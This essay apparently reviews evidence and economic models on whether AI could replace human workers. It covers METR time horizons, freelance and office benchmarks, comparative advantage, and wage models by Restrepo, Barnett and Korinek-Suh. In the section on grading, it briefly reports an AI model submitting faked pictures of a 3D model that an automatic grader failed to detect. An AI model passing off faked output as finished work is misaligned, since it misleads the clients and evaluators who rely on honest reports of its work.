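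### Whether people and organisations set the pace

Faster AI research does not necessarily speed up medicine, law or government. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of that transformation more than the technology will. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued that in fields where mistakes endanger people, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

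Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and others answer that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are a bottleneck but want to know how to shorten them, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations or by changing how regulators work. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect slow steps to change, so the two groups are closer than one would guess from the slogans, though they disagree about how quickly those steps will change.

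Competition makes established organisations less secure in some parts of the economy than in others. Where anyone can enter the market, AI can take over even if no existing firm reorganises, because new firms can run on AI agents from the start. Licences or legal powers protect hospitals, courts and parliaments from such rivals, so the pace there depends much more on whether the institutions themselves change.

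Open-ended research would test this disagreement better than another computer-checked proof, because both sides expect AI to do well when a machine can verify the answer. Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents do AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly with better models. If reviewers started accepting papers for which the agents had chosen the question, designed the experiments and interpreted the results, it would be much more likely that AI could soon drive its own improvement. If benchmark scores kept rising while reviewers kept rejecting the papers, it would seem more likely that METR's doubling holds only for well-specified tasks.

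The claim about institutions needs a separate test of how long discoveries take to come into ordinary use. For drugs, researchers could track the time from identifying a promising compound to approving it. If that time fell from years to months as AI improved, the slow steps would be getting shorter, as MacAskill and Moorhouse predict. If AI research ran at twice its old pace for several more years and the time to approval barely changed, Kapoor and colleagues would have the better account of what sets the speed of history, at least in medicine.

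## Could AI do every task with fewer resources than a person needs?

Premise 3 combines two claims: that AI can do every task people do, and that it can do each one with fewer resources than a person needs. The second doesn't follow from the first. For example, a helicopter can carry a commuter across the street, but walking takes fewer resources.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, describes an economy that has AGI and still faces this choice. The amount of any task that gets done, *X*, is

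$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

where *L* is the human work that goes into it, *Q* is the compute, and α is the compute it takes to replace one unit of human work. AGI means that α is finite for every task, but for some tasks it could still be enormous. An employer who pays *w* for a unit of human work and *q* for a unit of compute saves money by switching only if α*q* is less than *w*. So even with AI that could do everything, it might make sense to leave some jobs to people and use the computers elsewhere.

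AI can also be cheaper than people at some tasks long before it can do all of them. A system that can't fix a tap may already translate contracts for a small fraction of a translator's fee.

### Food and rent against chips and electricity

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, or about 1,400 including its share of the server and cooling, which is as much as 70 brains. But a brain needs a body, and an adult uses about 100 watts around the clock. Someone who works 40 hours a week has to eat for all 168, so each hour of work takes about 420 watt-hours of food, which is still less than a third of what the chip uses in an hour.

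The comparison reverses when measured in money, because food costs far more than electricity per unit of energy. An adult eats about 2.4 kilowatt-hours of food a day. At $10 a day, that is roughly $4 per kilowatt-hour, while a large American electricity customer pays about 10 cents. The table uses round American prices of $10 a day for food, $1,000 a month for rent, and $30,000 for a chip, plus another $30,000 for the chip's server and building. It assumes the chip runs non-stop for five years.

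| Cost per hour of work | Person | One chip |
|---|---|---|
| Food or electricity | $1.75 | $0.14 |
| Housing, or hardware and building | $5.77 | $1.37 |
| Total | $7.52 | $1.51 |

This comparison leaves out the cost of a person's childhood, schooling and medical care, and the cost of training the model. On these figures, an AI worker that needs fewer than about five chips costs less to keep than a person.

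The number of chips AI needs to do a person's work is very uncertain. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between $10^{16}$ and $10^{18}$ operations per second, which would take 10 to 1,000 H100s and cost $15 to $1,500 an hour. With the lower estimate of $10^{15}$, one H100 would be enough. But AI doesn't have to imitate a brain to do the same work, so market prices are a better guide. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a review by engineers with early access, put the price of using the model as an AI engineer at under $6 an hour. That is less than the cost of the food and rent in the table, though the reviewers were enthusiasts and software is what AI does best.

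Machines also have an advantage in land use. The world uses about 0.6 hectares of farmland per person, including pasture. A solar farm yields around 5 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so the same area could supply 30 kilowatts, enough for about 20 chips with their servers and cooling. Plants store about 1% or less of the sunlight that reaches them, while solar panels convert about a fifth to electricity. Much pasture is too steep or remote for panels, but where land suits both uses, AI operators could outbid livestock farmers for it.

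According to an essay from Epoch AI, the minimum resources needed to keep an AI running will likely end up well below what a person needs. People tire, lose concentration and forget, so an AI without these weaknesses would get more done per unit of energy even on hardware no more efficient than a brain. This argument concerns the distant future, and today's chips are still far less efficient than brains at many tasks. The predicted direction seems right, though, since chips improve every couple of years while brains stay the same.

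### The price of a finished task

An employer pays for usable work, and AI often fails. Suppose an office worker whose time costs $50 an hour needs three hours to turn sales records into a report, so the report costs $150. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, so an agent might need one hour. At Latent.Space's price, that hour costs $6. Checking the result then takes a person half an hour and costs $25. If the report is unusable, the office worker has to write it from scratch.

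For the chance of success, the best available stand-in is the 46% that OpenAI estimated for research tasks of two to four hours. The expected cost is

$$a + c + (1-p)H = 6 + 25 + 0.54 \times 150 = 112$$

where *a* is the price of the attempt, *c* the cost of checking, *p* the chance of success and *H* the cost of having a person do the work. Using the agent saves about a quarter.

Running the agent again after a failure is less likely to work than the first attempt, because failures cluster on certain tasks. If every attempt had an independent 46% chance of success, trying until one worked would cost only $67 on average. But METR found that on tasks near the limit of GPT-5's ability, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. If the inconsistent tasks succeed half the time, a task that has failed once has only about a one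 in six chance of working on the second try. Another attempt costs $31 with checking and saves $25 on average, so it is cheaper for the office worker to write the report.

The first attempt is worthwhile only if *a* + *c* is less than *pH*. For the sales report, checking can take up to about 75 minutes. The limit would be very different for other kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeeded without help between August and mid-October. EconoTimes reports rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. For a three-hour task, checking could take up to two and a quarter hours at the 79% rate, but only 38 minutes at the 25% rate.

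AI prices are falling extremely fast, but in the sales report example, a higher success rate would save more than a lower price. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, estimated in December 2025 that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. The 500-fold fall in the price of matching GPT-3.5 amounts to about eightfold a year or more. Stewart reports a newer finding from Epoch AI that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than it did for any other transformative technology. If the price fell sixfold in the next year, the agent's attempt at the sales report would cost $1 instead of $6, and the expected total would drop from $112 to $107. If the price stayed the same and the success rate rose to 80%, the total would drop to $61.

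So for ordinary office work, reliability and quick checking now matter more than cheap compute. When a computer can check the result, *c* falls almost to zero and an employer can tolerate many failures.

Total spending on AI can be high even when the price per hour is low. The AI that OpenAI's median researcher used in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, equivalent to 400 hours of work at Latent.Space's rate. For researchers at the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000, about double September's. EconoTimes notes that some of the growth came from switching to more expensive models. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep their coding agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that researchers value the agents highly.

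### What the tests cover

The most cited evidence that AI can do long tasks is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, or estimates how long they would take, and then fits a curve to an AI's success rate at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the AI will succeed half the time. It measures difficulty by how long a person would take, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon might need only one hour for a task that takes a person eight.

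METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its earlier tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new task set are estimates.

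A doubling of the horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the early growth may have been less impressive than it looked, but this doesn't apply to the recent growth, which is at horizons well above 30 minutes.

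METR says that a long horizon does not mean AI can replace an employee. The human times are for people new to the project, who would be much slower than a colleague who knows it. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. When METR judged the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests, the AI's performance dropped substantially.

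*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such horizons with records of how AI companies use their own models. Naam estimates that if the agent has to succeed 80% of the time, the horizon on real work is about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

A horizon of 16 minutes seems hard to square with agents that finish nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks, but the numbers fit. Between the two-to-four-hour band and the four-to-eight-hour band, OpenAI's success rate falls only from 46% to 35%. If success drops this slowly as tasks get longer, it also rises slowly as they get shorter. Extending METR's type of curve through those two points gives 50% success at a little over two hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The agents can do some long tasks and fail some short ones, which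 is awkward for an employer who wants to hand over a whole job. (Researchers may also give agents harder or vaguer tasks as the models improve, so the company's figures could understate the progress.)

Whole freelance projects are a harder test. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, contains 240 real projects together worth over $144,000, including architectural designs, animations, audio and web applications. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. People compare each result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best system produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, according to the Chinese technology report *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026). Part of the gain came from a second agent that inspected the work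 as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes.

Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, and 16.1% of its projects were accepted, so each accepted project cost up to about $930. Opus 4.8, with a $50 limit, cost up to $600 per accepted project. The professionals charged about $600 on average. The AI figures are upper limits because an agent may stop before spending its whole budget, but they leave out the time a client would spend checking roughly six of Fable 5's results to find a good one. A client who could tell in advance which projects Fable 5 would get right would pay at most $150 for each. Experience should make that easier, so the cost of using AI could fall a lot without any change in the models.

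Scores on GDPval are much higher. OpenAI built this test in 2025 from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, and experts judge the results without knowing which ones AI produced. Within months of the test's release, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the professionals in about 71% of comparisons. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the Remote Labor Index covers far more varied products, such as 3D models and videos. GDPval also supplies the files and instructions at the start, but much of the difficulty of real office work is finding out what the boss wants and where the right file is.

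*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, and none met the standard for an employee. Most occupations have no such test. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that 29 benchmarks covered 208 of 923 American occupations and 924 of 18,797 tasks (about 5% of tasks). The benchmarks cover computing well but include only 12 of 89 healthcare occupations. Current test results don't establish that AI can do every task, or that it fails at most of them.

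### When nobody can check the answer quickly

The unevenness has a lot to do with how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that the method is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to appear. For example, it might take years to find out whether a research direction was the right choice.

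METR's update included some tasks of this sort. Models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs good enough to use. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A year earlier, every model's test designs had been clearly below METR's bar, but Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above".

Tests have the same bias as training. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on these benchmarks. High scores are therefore mostly evidence about the kind of work AI was already likely to do well.

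AI isn't yet reliable enough to take over the grading. When the Center for AI Safety tried automatic graders on the Remote Labor Index, they overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about 2.5-fold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, which a grader could detect only by opening the model and looking at its geometry. A grader needs much the same skills as the worker, such as operating professional software and thinking like a client.

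For now, people have to check AI's work. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a report from OpenAI and academic partners on eight attempts to repair ageing scientific programs. The agents could update the code and make it faster, but much of the researchers' work shifted to verifying the results.

This obstacle looks real but not permanent. The Remote Labor Index depends on human judgement, and its scores rose more than sixfold in nine months, even if bigger budgets account for some of the rise. People also learn how to choose research projects after only a few successes and failures, which come slowly, so it is possible to learn from scarce feedback. But METR has so few tasks that call for judgement that they can't support a forecast of when AI will match people at them.

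### Work that might stay with people

Some of the tasks that seem likely to remain hard for AI are physical. A plumber has to find the leak, reach it and work out what the previous plumber did, and every kitchen is different. The main obstacle is technical rather than financial. Binder expects a mass-produced robot to cost $30,000. If it lasted five years and worked only an hour a day, it would cost about $16 an hour, far less than a plumber charges.

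Other work may stay human because customers want a person to do it. Restrepo doubts that this preference would last if AI provided much better service. An AI therapist could know a patient perfectly, never tire and be available at any hour, and few parents would refuse a sick child the best diagnosis because it lacked a human touch. Restrepo therefore treats the lack of a human touch as another shortcoming that AI can make up for with extra compute.

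That is convincing when the customer mainly wants a result, but less so when the person is part of what the customer is buying. Computers have played better chess than any human for about two decades, yet fans still follow the human world championship. Parents go to a school play to see their daughter perform, so a machine couldn't take her place however much compute it had. One test is whether the customer would mind learning afterwards that a machine had done the work. Most people would mind if it had written a letter of condolence, but not if it had prepared their tax return.

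A preference for human workers can fade. Passengers distrusted lifts without attendants for decades, but attendants are now a novelty found in expensive hotels. The preference also need not hold the economy back if the work is supplementary in Restrepo's sense, as arts and crafts, hospitality and judicial work might be, though this leaves open how much such work would pay.

The law may also keep judicial work human. In most countries, judges, jurors and members of parliament have to be people, even if a machine could draft a judgment well. Better AI would not remove every reason for these rules. A court can punish a corrupt judge, and patients can sue a careless doctor, but there is no comparable way to hold a model responsible.

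However, a rule that reserves a role for a person doesn't necessarily protect people's jobs. If the law requires a radiologist to sign every report, a hospital could have AI read the scans and pay one radiologist to sign hundreds of reports a day. Most radiologists would then lose their jobs.

Many jobs combine all of these limits. A nurse lifts patients, comforts them and gives drugs that only licensed staff may legally handle. A robot that could lift patients safely would remove only the technical limit. The hospital would still need nurses for the other work, though probably fewer of them.

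## Would comparative advantage keep human wages high enough to live on?

People might still find paid work even if AI could do every job better and more cheaply. Economists who expect this usually cite comparative advantage, the ability to produce something at a lower opportunity cost than someone else. Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of a resource, such as an hour of labour or computing time. David Ricardo made the idea famous in 1817 with an example in which Portugal needs less labour than England to make both cloth and wine. Both countries still gain if England makes the cloth, Portugal makes the wine, and they trade.

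The same reasoning applies to a person and a machine. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. In the time it takes to cook one meal, the AI could write five reports, but the person could write only half a report. If the AI spends an hour writing instead of cooking, it produces 100 more reports and 20 fewer meals. People can cook those 20 meals in ten hours, during which they would otherwise have written ten reports. The number of meals stays the same, and there are 90 more reports.

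Any price between half a report and five reports per meal leaves both the cook and the AI's owner better off. At three reports a meal, the cook earns six reports an hour instead of one.

### Scarce computers and human doctors

The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, used this reasoning to argue that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. The world has a limited amount of compute at any moment, and people don't need any to do their work. In Smith's example, a certain amount of compute can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. Using the compute for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so it goes to engineering and the human doctor sees the patient.

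Many readers replied that compute would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that a richer society has more valuable things to do with AI, so the opportunity cost of using it for ordinary jobs keeps rising. He is right that the cost would never reach zero, but wages depend on how high it stays. If five human appointments do as much good as one with the AI, a patient will pay the human doctor at most a fifth of the price of an AI appointment. When the compute for an AI appointment costs $2,000, that limit is $400, so the human can charge the full $200. If companies build data centres until the price falls to $500, the limit falls to $100, and at $50 it is $10, even though the doctor still has a comparative advantage in medicine.

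When he republished the essay in 2026, Smith stressed that he had only called this outcome possible. It requires a limit on AI that does not also apply to people. Compute is such a limit, and Smith thinks it may stay scarce because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. But people also need energy and land, and AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford food. Smith therefore now presents the essay as a case for restricting how much land and energy data centres may use.

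### What the theorem requires

Ricardo compared trade with self-sufficiency. A country that dislikes the price of foreign wine can make its own, so trade can't leave it worse off than it would be alone. This protects people only if they own themselves and their resources, may refuse to trade, and have enough land and equipment to live on if they do refuse. A conqueror would also want each prisoner to do the job with the lowest opportunity cost. Comparative advantage would describe that arrangement correctly, and the prisoners might get nothing from it. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes a related point about who would get Earth's sunlight.)

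Ricardo also assumed that each country keeps its own workers and land. If Portuguese landowners could take over English fields to feed more Portuguese workers, the English might no longer be able to support themselves. People and AI share one planet, so they can compete for the same land.

Even when all these conditions hold, the theorem sets no minimum wage. Comparative advantage depends only on how productive workers are at one task relative to another, while a worker's pay depends on how much the worker produces. Suppose the cook were a hundred times less productive, able to write 0.01 reports or cook 0.02 meals in an hour. A meal would still cost the cook half a report, and trade would still benefit both sides. But a ten-hour day would now produce a fifth of a meal, and trading it for reports wouldn't get the cook any more food. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative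 Advantage* makes the same objection in general terms, adding that the theorem would still hold if humans were left with a few tasks at a fraction of today's pay.

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, points out practical problems with employing people that the simple model leaves out. Explaining a job to a person may take longer than having an AI do it. People may also waste the resources they work with. If a delivery driver crashes more often than an AI would, the extra crashes could cost a company more than it saves on compute, even if the driver works for free.

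The most productive jobs for people could also change too quickly. Smith himself imagines medicine passing from people to AI and back within a decade, by which time medical schools have withered.

### Horses

Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after people had engines, but this did not keep them in work. The US agricultural census counted about 25 million horses and mules on farms in 1920, and by 1960 the Department of Agriculture put the number at about 3 million. In England, the number of working horses fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to under 2 million in 1924, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). Clark writes that all these horses could always have stayed in work at some wage, but that wage would not have paid for their feed.

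The number of horses in England peaked about seventy years after the first railway between cities opened. Trains created more work for horses, which hauled goods to and from the stations, until motor vehicles could do that too. So even if machines have raised demand for a worker for decades, that is weak evidence about what will happen once a machine can do the whole job.

Horses lost out even though, as Smith notes, food was getting cheaper. The expensive resources were city land for stables and the time people spent looking after the animals, and both had become more profitable in other uses.

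People might fare better than horses did for several reasons. Horses owned nothing and could not refuse to trade, so Ricardo's theorem never applied to them. Their owners also decided how many to breed. When engines replaced human muscle, people learned to drive, repair and sell engines, which no horse could do. People also own the machines, vote, and like buying things from each other. The preference for living workers has even helped horses a little, since the United States still has about 6.7 million of them by an industry estimate, many kept for riding.

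The ability to learn new jobs has protected people very well so far, but it would protect them much less from AI that could learn those jobs too. Ownership and votes are more lasting differences between people and horses, though they would support people through dividends and benefits rather than wages. The horse comparison shows that useful work can sell for less than it costs to support the worker, but because of these differences it doesn't show that people would die out.

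### If compute were the only scarce input

Restrepo reaches a more hopeful conclusion about wages. His model starts from the fact that anyone who does a task saves the compute that AI would have needed for it. Let $\alpha(\omega)$ be the compute it takes to replace one unit of human work on task $\omega$, and $L(\omega)$ the amount of human work that goes into the task. If AI does at least part of every task, an economy with total compute $Q$ has the equivalent of

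$$Q + \sum_{\omega} \alpha(\omega)\,L(\omega)$$

units of compute. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that twice as much of every kind of work produces twice as much output. Output is then proportional to this total.

People contribute most by doing whichever of their tasks would take the most compute to replace. Restrepo calls that amount the compute-equivalent units of a skill $s$, or $\mathrm{CEU}(s)$. If $H(s)$ is the number of people with that skill, output is

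$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_{s} \mathrm{CEU}(s)\,H(s)\right)$$

where $A$ is the output that one more unit of compute would add. Hiring one more person with skill $s$ adds $A \times \mathrm{CEU}(s)$, so in a competitive market that is the wage.

In other words, people earn what it would cost to rent the computers that could replace them. At the earlier price of $1.51 an hour for a chip, someone whose hardest task needs ten chips would earn about $15 an hour, and someone whose hardest task needs one would earn less than the $1.75 an hour that food costs. But this calculation uses today's prices, and if one chip could do a whole job, most goods would become much cheaper.

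Restrepo proves that, in his model, the average wage ends up at least as high as before AGI. If a representative 1% of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people used to, then with constant returns they would produce 1% of the old economy's output. If this were more than they add to the AGI economy, moving would raise total output, and in a competitive market they would already have moved. Their combined pay therefore can't be lower than before.

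Individual workers can still lose income. When AI can do all but one of a worker's tasks, the remaining task may pay very well because only humans can do it, but that premium disappears once AI can do it too.

The zone has the same role in this proof as self-sufficiency has in Ricardo's theorem, and it has the same weakness, because its inhabitants need fields, buildings and electricity. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if they have to compete with the AGI economy for limited supplies of these, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and income from land would still rise combined, but that would do little for people who rent rather than own land.

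### Work that the economy needs in order to grow

The formula for output applies when all work is bottleneck work. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, does too. Producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, doing science and keeping order are probably bottlenecks. Other work, such as hospitality, is supplementary, which means the economy can grow without limit while both the amount of that work and the value of an extra unit stay bounded.

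AI would eventually do every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one kind, the amount of it would stay fixed while everything else grew, until it became valuable enough to justify using compute for it. People could still do some of this work alongside AI, but they would no longer set its price. In the example of the cook, suppose there are enough AI systems to cook meals as well as write reports. A meal then sells for five reports, because an AI could write five reports in the time it takes to cook one meal. The human cook earns ten reports an hour, and adding a million more AI systems would not change that wage.

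Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but it would pay less than the cost of the compute needed to replace it, because employers would switch to AI if it paid more. Restrepo's model therefore allows for hotels and theatres with human staff, but the staff's wages would not keep rising with the economy.

As compute grows and wages do not, the labour share, the fraction of national income that is paid for work, shrinks. It cannot be more than

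$$\frac{\sum_{s} \mathrm{CEU}(s)\,H(s)}{Q + \sum_{s} \mathrm{CEU}(s)\,H(s)}$$

Suppose all 8 billion people work and replacing each of them takes $10^{18}$ operations per second, the highest estimate of the brain's computing power that Restrepo cites. Replacing all of them would then take $8 \times 10^{27}$ operations per second.

| Total compute (operations per second) | Upper limit on the labour share |
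|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ | nearly 100% |
| $10^{28}$ | 44% |
| $10^{30}$ | 0.8% |

The top row is Restrepo's figure for current capacity. The newer estimate of 15 million H100 equivalents is about fifteen times higher, but using it would not visibly change the limit. If capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach $10^{28}$ in about 14 years. With the lower brain estimate of $10^{15}$, the limit would fall below half in under seven years.

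In *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that such growth will last. They note that the annual improvement in microprocessors' performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. In this model, slow growth in compute would help labour's share of income, because human work would remain a large part of the total for longer.

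A tiny labour share would not by itself make anyone poor. Between the last two rows of the table, output grows 56-fold while wages stay the same. People would be economically irrelevant, but they could still live on their wages.

There is also some historical evidence that wages can rise as labour's share of income falls. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They conclude that more automation should raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied. Like Restrepo, they assume constant returns to scale.

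### When land runs short

Matthew Barnett's 2025 essay for Epoch AI drops that assumption. In Barnett's model, output is

$$Y = A\,L^{a}K^{b}W^{c}, \qquad a + b + c = 1$$

where $L$ is labour by people or AI, $K$ is capital such as machines and buildings, and $W$ is land or some other input that nobody can make more of. Here $A$ stands for the level of technology rather than the value of compute. The wage is what one more worker adds:

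$$w = \frac{\partial Y}{\partial L} = a\,A\,L^{a-1}K^{b}W^{c}$$

If labour and capital both grow $n$-fold while land and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by $n^{a+b-1} = n^{-c}$. It falls because each worker, human or AI, has less land to work with.

The wage falls much further when measured in land. The wage is $aY/L$ and the rent on a hectare is $cY/W$, so the wage divided by the rent is $aW/(cL)$. Multiplying labour by $n$ therefore divides the amount of land an hour's pay can rent by $n$. In the table, $c$ is 10%.

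| Growth in labour and capital | Wage, in goods generally | Wage, in land |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 79% of its old level | 10% |
| 1,000-fold | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 25% | 0.0001% |

The technology term $A$ cancels out of the ratio of rent to wages because general progress raises both by the same proportion. Such progress lets people buy more gadgets but not more land. Food becomes more affordable only if farmers learn to grow more of it per hectare. As a rough illustration, suppose the land that feeds one person rents for $200 a year and a worker earns $60,000. If farming methods didn't change, a 300-fold increase in labour would make that land cost the worker's entire wage. This calculation treats all land as interchangeable, although data centres can run in deserts where wheat won't grow.

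In an economy with only human workers, if pay drops below a subsistence wage, the lowest wage on which a person can stay alive, people die or have fewer children, and the shortage of workers eventually pushes pay up again. AI would remove this lower limit on wages. On the earlier figures, food and rent cost $7.52 per hour of work and a chip costs $1.51. If one chip could do a person's job, companies would keep adding chips while the going rate was $3 an hour, which is enough to pay for the chip but not for the person's food and rent.

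Barnett expects new technology to keep wages up for a while, but not forever. Productivity growth of only 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about $10^{129}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. That is a good reason to think growth must end at some point, but little reason to think it will end this century. The nearer-term danger is that AI systems multiply faster than the factories and railways they work with. If $a$ is 0.6, a tenfold increase in labour with nothing else changing cuts wages by 60%.

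Barnett guesses that the chance of human wages falling below subsistence level is roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These estimates allow for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer them. Even with wages that low, Barnett thinks people might live comfortably on investments, benefits or charity.

### Is compute the only scarce input?

Restrepo and Barnett disagree mainly because Restrepo treats compute as the only scarce input besides human skill, while Barnett includes land and energy. Trammell's *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* shows that the effect on wages depends heavily on which inputs are scarce. Even if a robot could do a person's work using a kilowatt-hour of electricity, Trammell argues, the person could go on earning as much as before, because the kilowatt-hour would then produce something valuable and its price would rise.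 In his basic model, full automation reliably lowers wages only if machines are very close substitutes for people and output grows more slowly than the combined growth of labour and capital. A shortage of land or energy would slow output growth in this way.

Trammell thinks the shortage matters little at today's scale, because only a small share of income goes to the owners of natural resources. That is reasonable for now, but the same reasoning would not carry over to an economy a thousand times larger. Growing that much takes about ten doublings, which would take about 8 to 22 years at the rates Binder calculated for an economy in which machines can do everything. Restrepo's model could therefore describe the first years after full automation fairly well, and Barnett's the decades after that. An early sign of the shift would be an hour's pay buying less electricity, food or living space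 while the economy boomed.

Wages could fall even without a shortage of land. If machines that work alone improve faster than the tools people use, investors will put their money into the machines. For example, a warehouse owner might stop replacing forklifts that need drivers. Trammell shows that, in an extreme case, wages could fall towards zero because people would have almost nothing to work with.

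### Why wages could rise before they collapse

Restrepo and Barnett focus on where wages end up. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how they get there. In the model, machines take over tasks in order of complexity, and production needs every kind of task. At first this helps workers, who move to the remaining tasks and become more valuable as machines produce more of everything else. Once machines can do more than a fraction $K/(K+L)$ of all tasks, where $K$ is the amount of capital and $L$ the amount of labour, there are too many workers for the tasks that are left. Some then have to compete with machines directly, and a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital.

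In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, there is ten times as much capital as labour. When machines can do about 83% of tasks, wages are nearly seven times what they would be with no automation, which would give workers good reason for optimism. But by the time machines can do 91%, wages have fallen about 85% from that peak.

Their simulations over time show a similar pattern. If full automation takes 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. If automation surges suddenly but some tasks still can't be automated, wages collapse and start to recover around the ninth year, when investment has caught up.

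Trammell objects that the size of the collapse depends on which features of today's economy Korinek and Suh chose to hold constant as machines become perfect substitutes for people. A different choice could give almost any final wage, and Trammell reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for theirs. The warning that wages can suddenly start to fall is therefore more reliable than any figure for how far they would fall.

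Restrepo's proof that average wages end up higher is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's basic model because the two results have different starting points. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute at all. Korinek and Suh's collapse is a fall from the peak reached under partial automation, and it leaves wages no lower than they would be with no automation. Today's workers already earn more because of machines, so they could lose a great deal without contradicting Restrepo's result. Thompson and colleagues make this point too, and cite research showing that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

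Korinek and Suh also tested what happens when a fixed input such as minerals receives 10% of income. Even in a scenario where some tasks always remain for people, wages peak after about ten years, and labour is no longer scarce after 25 years. Automating research can instead make wages grow faster and faster. They consider both effects likely but did not combine them in one model, so their work does not show which would be stronger.

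### Jobs and pay so far

Rising or steady wages today would fit both the hopeful models and the worrying ones, because workers in Korinek and Suh's model also do well at first. The data can show whether AI has started to replace people in particular jobs, but studies conflict on this.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll software company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, while the employment of experienced workers held steady. Employment changed much more than pay, and the decline was concentrated in occupations where AI replaces work instead of assisting with it. The result also held when technology firms were excluded, so a slump in that industry does not explain it.

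Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found nearly the reverse. Their study for the investment firm Apollo compared 321 occupations by how much people actually use Anthropic's Claude for the work. Heavy use was associated with a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023, but no detectable job losses. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter, while top earners saw no significant effect. Both studies could be partly right, because an average for a whole occupation can hide a fall in hiring of young workers. But their findings differ on whether employers adjust pay or headcount, so neither is a firm basis for a forecast.

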